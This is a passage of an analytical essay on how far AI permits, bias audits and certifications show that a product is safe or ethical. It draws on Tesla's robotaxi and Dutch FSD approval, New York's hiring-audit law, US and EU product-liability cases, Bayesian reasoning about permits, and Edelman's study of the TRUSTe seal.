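Tesla's ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area is a better candidate for legitimacy laundering. The company announced it in the summer of 2025 under the name "Robotaxi", but a person drives the car with help from Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla had a DMV testing permit, which doesn't cover commercial passenger service, and a charter permit of the kind limousine companies typically use. It did not have permission to carry passengers in driverless cars, and the Public Utilities Commission said it had not applied for any, according to San Jose Inside's *Tesla’s Bay Area Employees-only ‘Robotaxi’ Rollout in Bay Area Has Human Driver*.

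Someone who sees a "Robotaxi" operating openly in a state that licenses robotaxis will naturally assume that the state has licensed it. The name therefore implied a permission that Tesla didn't have. There is a little evidence that people were misled. Emails obtained by Reuters show that the announcement surprised and alarmed state and federal officials, and that a senior state transport official asked Tesla whether it would clear up the "public confusion". The Tesla employee did not directly respond, according to Reuters' *Musk’s robotaxi plans for San Francisco alarmed, confused regulators, emails show*. This is only one official's impression, but officials do hear from the public.

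The service also receives less official scrutiny than its competitors. Waymo and Zoox must send the commission quarterly data, which the public can read. Electrek (2026) reported that a commission official confirmed in March 2026 that Tesla's service is "not subject to" those requirements. A month earlier, Tesla told regulators that the service relied on human drivers in the cars and on remote operators, according to The News Wheel's *Tesla Is Not Running a Robotaxi Service in California, State Regulator Confirms*. Tesla nevertheless offered the service to customers under a brand that implied the cars were driverless.

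Still, officials apply the charter rules because there is a driver, and they would do so even if Tesla called the service a limousine, so the name did not cause the lighter scrutiny. The case passes the first test, probably passes the second in part, and fails the third.

### Tesla's Dutch approval

In November 2025, Tesla posted on X that the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, "has committed to granting" national approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in February 2026, as Reuters reported. Tesla urged customers to contact the agency and thank it. RDW asked people to stop contacting its customer service and said that it and Tesla had agreed only on a schedule, under which Tesla was expected to demonstrate in February that the system met the standards.

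The approval came on 10 April 2026. This time Tesla described it accurately, announcing that the system "has been approved in the Netherlands" and would soon be available there (Electrek, 2026). RDW added that a car with the system "is not self-driving" and that the driver remains responsible, both of which Tesla's product name obscures. RDW also said that the European version of the software is not comparable to the American one.

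This examination was much more thorough than most of the permits in the earlier sections require. RDW says it carried out more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, checked how Tesla had collected its data, and compared cars using the system with recent Teslas that did not have it. But in April RDW described the system as "safer than other driver assistance systems", and by June, in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, it was describing the system as "at least as safe as" them. So regulators can also overstate what a permit proves, and people have less reason to doubt a regulator than a company.

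Soon after the approval, a Tesla policy manager emailed Swedish regulators to ask for a similar one. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026), he attached slides in which Tesla claimed that its cars travel more than seven times as far between crashes when using the system as the average American driver does. Tesla also claimed in the slides that the system could have saved 32,000 lives. Newmobility.news (2026) reported that Reuters asked 11 independent traffic-safety researchers about the method behind Tesla's figures, and ten called the presentation misleading marketing.

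RDW says it did not rely on those statistics, so anyone who took the Dutch approval as confirming the "seven times" figure would have been wrong. Tesla made both points to the same people, but it isn't clear that the company otherwise encouraged this reading. Swedish officials, unlike customers, could also ask RDW what it had tested.

Tesla's system continued to face criticism after RDW approved it. Within a week, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, sent RDW detailed concerns in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). RDW required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. France's transport minister said in July that the country would not approve the system in its current form. Germany's transport ministry called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading, and Tesla agreed to sell the system in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving", according to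 Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026). On the renamed German web page, Tesla still tells customers that the system is "7x safer" than human drivers. Tesla also still uses the old name in the United States, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). EU member states may vote on approval for the whole bloc on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

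The approval has made public scrutiny harder in one respect, though. RDW will not release its test results or explain how it measured safety, because it says this would reveal Tesla's commercial secrets. Tesla had pressed for confidentiality since late 2024. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reports that in April 2025 a Tesla representative asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a particular document, and said Tesla could not provide more information until the matter was clear. RDW says it makes its own decisions about what to withhold. Whoever decides, outsiders cannot check the evidence behind the approval. Frank Mutze of ETSC told Reuters that the public can only trust that the authorities "have done their homework".

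In this case, people want to ask questions, but the company can point to an approval whose basis nobody outside government can examine. A permit may be more likely to protect a product from criticism this way than by leading people to believe the company's claim and lose interest.

### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is a test case for symbolic compliance in AI. The law, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

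The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, though this may violate other discrimination laws. The audit does not have to cover age, disability, or whether the tool picks people who are good at the job.

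A firm whose system has been audited can truthfully call it "independently audited for bias", but the phrase sounds like "found to be unbiased". In *AI Gatekeepers*, Langenbucher describes an "expectation gap" between what the public assumes certification of AI compliance covers and the narrow task that certifiers perform. She also argues that newer certifiers have a reason to issue overly positive certificates because they have little reputation to lose.

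Few employers could have exploited the gap, because few have posted an audit. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Under 5% of the employers had posted an audit, but the rest did not necessarily break the law. The rules apply only if a tool's output outweighs every other factor or can overrule a human decision, and the employer judges whether its tool meets that test. An employer that lets recruiters make the final decision can conclude that the law doesn't apply and post nothing. An outsider can't tell that employer from one that uses no such tool, or from one that is breaking the law.

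In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. When it reviewed 32 companies, it found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. They also called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, and staff sent three-quarters of the calls to the wrong place.

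Edelman's account only partly fits New York. She described employers who set up visible procedures and authorities who accepted them as proof. Most employers in New York did not set up such procedures, and the authorities seldom looked. A company that wants to avoid questions about its hiring software may find it simpler to say nothing than to advertise an audit.

### Does compliance end ethical review inside a company?

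A permit could also mislead the company that holds it. Managers might decide that once the lawyers have signed off, nobody needs to ask whether the product is fair. Or applying for the permit might lead them to ask questions that nobody had asked before. There is hardly any direct evidence about AI permits, since companies rarely let researchers watch them make decisions, but research on privacy law gives some support to both possibilities.

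Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed privacy officers in five countries for *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). In the United States and Germany, many treated the law as a starting point and had real influence over how their companies designed products. In France and Spain, where companies had to spend more effort registering their data processing with the authorities, the job was more often clerical. Bamberger and Mulligan thought that broad legal duties, combined with pressure from regulators and the press, made companies think harder about privacy than detailed paperwork did. However, they had sought out officers with a reputation for leadership, who may have described their companies at their best.

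In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2019), the legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman applied Edelman's ideas to privacy. He described American companies that left compliance to outside vendors and junior staff, who produced policies, assessments and training records that had little effect on the products. The engineers who made the important decisions often had no part in compliance.

If the same holds for AI, the design of a permit will affect what happens inside the company. Managers can easily stop thinking about the matter once they have filled in a form and signed it. But if the application must explain why the remaining risk to pedestrians is acceptable, somebody at least has to write down an answer, which an engineer who disagrees can then challenge.

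## Does a permit protect a firm in court?

A permit usually helps an American firm defend itself in court, but it rarely decides the case. The firm can tell the jury that it followed the regulations, but the jury can still find that the firm should have done more to prevent an injury. The main exception is when federal law bars claims under state law, as it does for most claims about medical devices with full premarket approval. In the European Union, too, a product can meet every safety rule and still be legally defective.

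In these cases a judge or jury decides whether conduct that the state allowed was good enough, which is close to the question an ethical observer would ask. But most of the cases concern physical injuries. Someone with a complaint about privacy or unfair treatment generally has to rely on other laws.

### Evidence of care, but not proof

Under section 288C of the second Restatement of Torts, a firm that complied with a statute or regulation can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken further precautions. The Restatements of Torts summarise US law on civil wrongs, and courts often follow them. They are published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars.

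Breaking a rule has a much stronger effect in court than following one. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), anyone who violates a safety statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute was designed to prevent that type of accident and protect people like the victim. One excuse is that obeying the statute would have been more dangerous than breaking it.

The law treats regulation as a minimum because regulators can't think of every worthwhile precaution. Judges often assess a precaution by comparing its cost with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road adds $50 to the price of a car and, over the car's life, reduces the chance of an accident that does $10 million of harm by one in 100,000. The expected saving is $10 million divided by 100,000, or $100, so a careful manufacturer would fit the camera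 even if no rule required it.

Following common industry practice doesn't necessarily protect a firm either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without radios missed a storm warning. The court held their owners responsible even though many other tug owners didn't supply radios, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

States give different weight to compliance. Under a New Mexico jury instruction, NMOneSource's *Ordinary care; evidence*, compliance is evidence of ordinary care but "is not conclusive". According to Wittlin, in *Evidence of Compliance*, Pennsylvania's highest court ruled in 2023 that juries in product liability cases should not hear about compliance. Texas law, by contrast, presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product's design met the applicable federal safety standards. The Texas Supreme Court threw out a jury's verdict over a seat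 belt because the injured passenger had not overcome that presumption by showing that the federal standard was inadequate or that the company had withheld information from the government.

Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed a fairly small sample of reported US decisions and found that compliance with a standard was "almost never conclusive". They expect that complying with AI standards will at first do little to protect firms in court. Established standards deserve respect partly because they draw on years of experience with accidents, and AI standards are too new to do so.

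A missing permit doesn't decide a case either. Hurwitz and Lu describe a 1926 New York case in which a patient sued a man who had treated her without a medical licence. The appeal court held that the missing licence alone did not show he had treated her carelessly.

### Two lawsuits against Medtronic

How well a permit protects a firm in court depends heavily on the kind of permit, as two Supreme Court cases involving the manufacturer Medtronic show. Both cases centered on a 1976 federal law that stops states from imposing medical device safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In each case, Medtronic argued that a damages award under state law would amount to such a requirement.

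The earlier case concerned a pacemaker lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. In 1982 the FDA found that Medtronic's new lead was substantially equivalent to leads already on sale. Lora Lohr received one in 1987. Three years later her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause.

In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let Lora Lohr sue Medtronic over the design of her pacemaker lead, which the FDA had cleared through its 510(k) process. The Court quoted a lower court's remark that this process "is focused on equivalence, not safety". An average 510(k) review took 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval. The FDA had not required Medtronic to design the lead in any particular way, so a jury could criticise the design without contradicting the agency. The FDA's letter to Medtronic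 had also warned that the finding of equivalence did not denote official approval.

The second case concerned a balloon catheter that had received premarket approval in 1994. Two years later a doctor used it to widen Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The label warned against using it in arteries as calcified as his, and against inflating it beyond eight atmospheres of pressure. The doctor inflated it to ten, and it burst. Riegel needed life support and emergency bypass surgery.

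Medtronic won in the US Supreme Court case *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2008). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that premarket approval "is federal safety review", not an exemption from it. The FDA had weighed the catheter's probable benefits against its risks, and Medtronic could not change the design in a way that affected safety without permission. A state jury that demanded a safer but less effective catheter would therefore be overruling the FDA. Scalia also thought juries were badly placed to make this judgement because they see the patient the device injured but not the patients it helped.

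Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only justice who would have let the Riegels' claims proceed, replied that Congress had passed the 1976 law to protect patients after a series of dangerous devices. She found no sign that Congress had meant to take away patients' right to sue, especially since it had created no federal compensation in its place. She also quoted a former FDA chief counsel, who said that even the most thorough regulation may fail to identify a product's problems.

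Premarket approval is the best evidence of safety that the FDA offers, but, as Ginsburg's objection shows, it leaves patients with less chance of redress if a device turns out to be dangerous. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements, as Scalia acknowledged, but they generally can't sue on the ground that those requirements were too weak.

In ruling for Medtronic, the court decided only that the FDA, and not a New York jury, had the authority to judge the catheter's design. It didn't decide whether the catheter was well designed. A company that wins this way can truthfully say that it isn't liable, but no court has found that it acted well.

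### Protection depends on what officials decided

Together, the two cases suggest that a permit protects a firm more when officials have examined more. In *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, Geistfeld (2014) helps to explain this by arguing that courts should defer to a policy decision that lawmakers have made, but only on the questions it resolved. Ohio judges, for example, refused to make property owners pay pedestrians who slipped on snowy pavements, even though the owners had broken an ordinance requiring them to clear the snow. The judges thought the ordinance was meant to help the city with its work. It did not settle whether owners owed a duty to everyone who walked past.

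A permit based on a regulator's review of one risk should not protect a firm from a claim about another. For example, a review of a robotaxi's braking has little bearing on whether the company should have told passengers that it was recording them.

How closely officials examined a product doesn't explain every case, however. The FDA also examines new drugs thoroughly, yet in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court upheld an award to a musician who had lost her arm after an injection of an approved drug. The 1976 law bans extra state requirements for devices but not for drugs. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the court blocked a claim that a car should have had an airbag, even though manufacturers certify their own cars and no official had examined this one. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint, and the claim would have removed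 that choice. Protection therefore depends on what officials decided and what Congress wrote, as well as on how closely officials examined the product.

*Lohr* applies to almost all medical AI, because it reached the market through 510(k) clearance. Defence lawyers say that *Lohr* is out of date. An article on vLex, *Can What The Supreme Court Said About Device Clearance In Lohr*, argues that the case concerned a temporary process for devices modelled on those sold before 1976, and that the FDA now actually decides whether to allow a device onto the market. This is a fair point about products such as BriefCase, whose maker had to submit performance results. But *Lohr* is still the law, and some judges have gone further by keeping clearance out of evidence. In 2016, a federal appeals court agreed that telling the jury in a surgical mesh case about 510(k) clearance could mislead it into thinking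 the FDA had found the mesh safe.

### Who answers for a bad certificate?

The European case over PIP breast implants concerned the certifier, not the manufacturer. PIP, a French company, sold implants with a CE marking, and TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had assessed its quality system. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. The company became insolvent, and a French court later sent its founder to prison for fraud. The certificate didn't protect PIP, but the women who had its implants could no longer get much money from the company.

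Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland, the notified body, for €40,000. It had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, but had never examined the implants or PIP's business records. Schmitt argued that checking the invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case, C-219/15, in February 2017. It held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But if the body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps needed to fulfil its obligations. The court also said that notified bodies exist partly to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when a careless body must compensate them.

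National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim a few months later because TÜV Rheinland had received no warning signs that should have prompted it to do more. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. EU law has since become stricter and now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to medical device manufacturers.

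The PIP case is a warning for AI because people may assume that a certified product has been tested more thoroughly than it has. A woman with PIP implants could reasonably have believed that somebody had tested what was inside them, when TÜV Rheinland had looked mainly at documents and procedures. The AI Act gives notified bodies wider powers to test a system and generally requires them to carry liability insurance. But a biometric company determined to hide bad results could still deceive an assessor who relies on its files.

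### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. It counts software, including AI, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product.

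A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider safety rules along with everything else, such as how the product may change as it learns. Breaking a mandatory safety rule creates a presumption that the product is defective, if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, but meeting the rules doesn't create a presumption that it is safe. American law has much the same imbalance.

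Compliance is a complete defence only if the law forced the manufacturer to build in the feature that hurt someone. This defence doesn't help a company that merely had permission to sell a design of its own choosing.

Under the directive, a manufacturer is also normally not liable for a defect that appeared only after sale, but it can't use this defence if the defect came from an update under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A company whose medical AI was accurate when the notified body assessed it may therefore still have to pay compensation if a later version misses tumours.

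Injured people will also find it easier to prove their case. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The technical files that the AI Act requires companies to write could therefore help a claimant even if no official has ever read them.

But the directive covers only certain kinds of harm: death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of personal data files. Discrimination and invasion of privacy don't count by themselves. A woman rejected by biased hiring software would have to rely on equality or data protection law instead. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

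### Tesla and the crash in Key Largo

The largest American verdict so far over driver-assistance software concerned a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour (Insurance Journal, 2026) and hit a parked SUV. It killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

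The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot should have refused to work on that kind of road, used a camera to check that McGee was paying attention, and braked. In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It set total compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages.

Tesla (2025) asked Judge Beth Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that the car was not defective and that McGee alone had caused the crash. She refused in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The appeal was still pending in July, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

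The chamber, a business federation, supports Tesla. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), it and three other groups argue that the car met or exceeded every industry standard of the time. They say the features the jury wanted were not customary in 2019, and that automatic braking for objects outside the lane could have made cars stop for no reason. They also note that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode some of Autopilot's functions. They warn that if adding one safety feature exposes a company to liability for leaving out others, companies may stop adding any.

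That last argument deserves some weight. But as *The T.J. Hooper* shows, a jury doesn't have to accept industry custom as good enough, and some of the technology did exist. Since 2017, General Motors had sold a system that watched the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped highways. The chamber also says that engineers and safety regulators, not juries, should oversee design choices. But no regulator had reviewed Autopilot before sale, and federal standards did not cover how such systems perform, so there was little official judgement to comply with. Even when a firm does comply, Florida courts treat that as evidence of care that is "not conclusive", in the words of the Florida Third District Court of Appeal in *Nicosia v. Otis Elevator Co* (1989).

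Compliance may help Tesla more against the punitive damages. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeal court refused to allow a claim for punitive damages over another Autopilot crash, partly because the system met all industry and regulatory standards. Florida reserves these damages for extreme misconduct, and a company that follows the applicable standards is less likely to have been reckless. So compliance can be fairly good evidence that a company was not indifferent to people's lives, but much weaker evidence that it took enough care.

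Even if the punitive damages are upheld, they may be reduced. Florida normally limits them to three times the compensation. Judge Bloom calculated the limit from the full $129 million in compensation, which made it $387 million. The chamber argues that only Tesla's share should count, which would reduce the limit to about $128 million.

Cases in which an AI company held a permit would be more informative, but they tend to settle. Cruise had California's permission to run a driverless service when its car dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and it reportedly paid her at least $8 million without a trial. The makers of the chatbot Character.AI, which needed no permit, agreed in January 2026 to settle with a mother who blamed the chatbot for her son's death. A judge had earlier allowed her main claims to proceed. Such settlements compensate people but leave no ruling on how much weight courts should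 give a permit or the absence of any rule.

### Should certified developers get a legal shield?

Some legislators want to give AI companies more protection than courts would. Under California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the state would license private organisations to certify AI models and applications. A developer with a certificate would gain a defence against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a federal bill from the same year, would protect developers of AI tools for professionals such as doctors if they published certain information about how the tools work. The bill wouldn't require anyone outside the company to examine the tools.

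Supporters of the Californian approach say it would give companies a strong reason to submit to outside scrutiny, which is now voluntary. They also say that specialist certifiers could update their requirements faster than a legislature could, and that companies would know in advance what was expected rather than learning it from a jury years after an accident. The argument is serious because few AI companies would otherwise invite an outsider to judge whether their products are safe enough to sell.

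Critics worry that certifiers would compete for customers by being lenient, because developers would choose and pay them. The legal defence could also cover harms the certifier had not examined. SB 813 emphasised dangers such as cyber-attacks, biological weapons and AI systems that escape control, but its defence applied to personal injuries in general. A family suing over a chatbot's dangerous medical advice might then have to overcome a defence based on a certificate that had little to do with medical advice. Under the reasoning in *Lohr*, such a certificate should carry little weight.

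Broad legal protection for approved products can leave injured people unable to sue, as it did in Michigan. For almost three decades, state law protected drug companies from nearly all lawsuits over FDA-approved drugs. When patients elsewhere sued over Vioxx, people in Michigan generally could not. The state repealed the law in 2023.

A narrower shield would avoid some of these problems. It could apply only to risks that the certifier had tested, and it could disappear if the developer had misled the certifier. It could also create a presumption against liability that the injured person may rebut, as Texas does for products that meet federal standards. The developer would still benefit from being examined, and the injured person could still show that the examination had missed the danger.

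Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025. SB 813 lapsed when California's two-year legislative session closed on 30 November 2026, unless the state had enacted it before then. The RISE Act will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

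## How much should a permit change a careful observer's mind?

A permit should make an observer more confident that a system meets a standard only if systems that meet the standard are more likely to get the permit than systems that don't. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely they are to get it, and the same permit can have very different ratios for different standards. The probabilities in the examples below are illustrative, because nobody appears to have measured them for real AI permits.

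### One standard at a time

Suppose 200 companies apply to run driverless taxis, and half of their systems meet the standard for bystander safety. An observer who knows only that a company has applied should put the chance that its system meets the standard at 50%. If officials give permits to 90 of the 100 systems that meet the standard and 30 of the 100 that don't, then 90 of the 120 companies with permits, or 75%, have systems that meet it.

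Bayes' rule gives the same answer more quickly. The odds after the permit equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. Here the odds start at 1 to 1 and the likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3, so the odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The table shows how the answer changes with the pass rates.

| Situation | Pass rate if the system meets the standard | Pass rate if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Chance after the permit |
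|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials examine the standard well | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% |
| Officials examine it but pass nearly everyone | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 51% |
| The permit does not cover the standard | 80% | 80% | 1 | 50% |
| Cutting corners on the standard helps a firm apply | 70% | 80% | 0.875 | 47% |

Neglecting privacy could help a company get a permit. For example, a robotaxi company might keep every second of video of people on the street and use it to train its software. Its cars might then recognise pedestrians better and do better in the safety review. The permit would be good evidence that the cars are safe, but also slight evidence that the company handles privacy badly.

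The observer's initial estimate matters too. With a likelihood ratio of 3, a permit raises a 10% chance that the system meets ethical standards to 25%, and a 90% chance to 96%. Someone who thinks software can rarely read emotions from faces can respect the regulator's work and still doubt an emotion-reading product it approved.

Observers rarely know the pass rates, but they can make a rough guess by imagining a system that fails the standard and asking where somebody would stop it. A car that often failed to detect pedestrians at night might hit something during its test miles, or an official might notice a gap in the safety case. A company that kept identifiable video of bystanders would go through the same Californian procedure without anyone raising the issue. The permit should therefore change the San Francisco pedestrian's mind about the car's safety but hardly at all about the video.

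A regulator's overall pass rate is of limited use in judging how much evidence a permit provides, because it leaves out companies that never applied. Suppose 80% of the companies that meet a standard apply and 95% of those pass, while only 30% of the companies that fail it apply and 90% of those pass. Officials would seem to approve almost everyone, yet 76% of the companies that meet the standard would end up with a permit, compared with 27% of those that don't, a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. Nearly all of that difference arises because the prospect of examination deters more of the companies that fail the standard from applying.

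### Two standards out of eight

Strong evidence that a system meets a couple of standards does little to show that it meets all eight. Suppose a system has a 0.8 probability of meeting each standard, independently of the others. The probability that it meets all eight is 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. If a permit raises the probabilities for user safety and bystander safety to 0.95 each, the probability of meeting all eight rises to 0.95² × 0.8⁶, or about 0.24. Certainty about both would raise it only to about 0.26.

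The best argument for reading a permit more broadly is that the standards are not independent, because good engineers, honest managers and enough money may help a company meet most of them. Suppose half of all companies are careful and meet each standard with probability 0.95, while the other half are careless and meet each with probability 0.65. The average is still 0.8, but the probability of meeting all eight is now about 0.35, because good results cluster in the same companies. If a permit shows that a system meets the two safety standards, the company is probably careful, and the probability of meeting all eight rises to about 0.52.

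That is a big improvement on 0.26, so a permit can be evidence about things no official examined. But the gain for any single unexamined standard is small. In this example, the probability that the company handles privacy properly rises from 0.80 to about 0.85.

It is unclear how strongly meeting one standard is associated with meeting the others among AI companies. AI medical devices with no reported clinical testing seem more likely to be recalled, but this links one part of safety to another and isn't evidence about privacy or fairness. A company facing an inspection also has a reason to move staff and money towards whatever the inspectors examine. Some standards may conflict, as when adding cameras to a car makes it safer for pedestrians but also records more of them.

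### What a signal has to cost

Employers can't see in advance how productive an applicant will be, but they can see how much education she has. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence argued that education can signal which applicants are productive only if it is less burdensome for them than for the others, counting money, time and effort. If a degree were equally hard for everybody, everybody would make the same decision about getting one, and employers would learn nothing from it.

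In his numerical example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches some level *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. Reaching that level raises a worker's pay by 1, which is worthwhile for the less productive workers only if *y*\* is below 1, and for the more productive ones only if it is below 2. If employers set the level between 1 and 2, education identifies the productive workers perfectly, although in the example it makes nobody more productive.

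A permit can work in the same way if careless companies find it harder to get. California's small application fee doesn't separate careful companies from careless ones, because every company pays the same amount and can easily afford it. Having to write a safety case might, because a company that has tested its cars thoroughly already has the evidence, while one that hasn't must go back and produce it, or invent it and sign under penalty of perjury.

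Spence added in a footnote that a signal can work for one kind of ability and not another, because its cost may be related to only one of them. For example, a company may spend less on a safety case if its cars are safe, but handling video of bystanders decently may not lower that cost.

His condition also becomes harder to meet as the reward grows. If education raised a worker's pay by 3 instead of 1, *y*\* would have to be above 3 to keep the less productive workers out. This is a problem for *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues that voluntary certification should distinguish better AI systems from merely compliant ones, and that buyers, regulators and investors should base decisions on it. A certificate that wins contracts is also worth more to weak companies, so its requirements would have to get tougher as it became more popular.

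Permits differ from Spence's example in two ways. First, his workers can't become more productive, but a careless company can make its cars safer in order to get a permit. A permit can therefore be good evidence even if it doesn't separate careful companies from careless ones, provided that no company can get one without doing the safety work. Second, employers who overrate a qualification eventually see how the people they hired perform and correct their beliefs. A pedestrian seldom finds out what a company did with her video, so she can be wrong for years about what its permit covers.

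### When the wrong companies want the label

A certificate that is easy to get may attract mainly those with something to hide, which economists call adverse selection. In the 2000s many websites displayed seals from organisations such as TRUSTe, which charged sites up to $7,999 a year for certifying their privacy practices. Benjamin Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with seals deserved more trust. (He is not the Edelman who described symbolic compliance.)

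He started from the same rule as the examples above, that a seal should increase trust only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones. He then looked up how about half a million of the web's most popular sites had done in automated tests by SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor gave each web form a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed each site's downloads on a virtual computer to check for spyware.

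| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 0.45, so a visitor who thought a site was 50% likely to be trustworthy should have lowered that estimate to about 31% on seeing the seal. The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type of address, and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

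TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments, and the sites it judged were also its customers. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. None of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a change from a member. BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, and its members did slightly better than other sites, but only three of its members were bad sites, so the difference could be due to chance.

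The TRUSTe seal also seems to have got worse over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 counted as untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman suggested that users were slow to learn, so later members could benefit from the reputation that earlier ones had earned. But he applied recent test results to the old membership lists, and some sites may have changed since then.

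TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of these findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman. If untrustworthy sites apply much more often than others, turning away 12% of applicants may not make up for it. And a site can improve its privacy policy but still annoy people, as with Maxmoolah.com, a certified site that brought a test address 485 emails a week.

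TRUSTe's rules didn't limit how many emails a site could send or its use of bundled advertising software, both of which SiteAdvisor measured. The seal was therefore bad evidence about conduct it didn't cover. The study is a useful warning against treating a narrow permit as a general sign of good conduct, as Edelman thought web users treated seals.

### Why compulsory permits may be different

Edelman's result depended on sites being able to choose whether to have a seal. Any company that wants to run driverless taxis in California has to apply for a permit, so shady companies have no special reason to apply. The DMV also doesn't depend on applicants' fees the way TRUSTe did, and it can take cars off the road. The study therefore isn't evidence that licensed AI systems are worse than unlicensed ones.

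However, a compulsory permit doesn't help anyone choose between products that all have it. Every robotaxi that lawfully carries passengers without a driver in San Francisco has a permit, so a passenger learns nothing about one company by finding out that it has one. She can only infer that all of them did better than systems that the state kept off the road or whose makers never applied.

Adverse selection can also return when companies choose between routes to deployment. A robotaxi company can launch in Texas, where it needs no safety case. The provider of a biometric system can look for a lenient notified body. The company with the weakest evidence gains most from the easiest route, so a permit should change an observer's mind less if its holder could have chosen a harder route.

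### When a permit is missing

A refusal can be stronger evidence than a permit. In the first example, officials refused 10 of the 100 systems that met the standard and 70 of the 100 that didn't, so a refused system has a 12.5% chance of meeting the standard. But a system can lack a permit for many reasons other than being refused on its merits.

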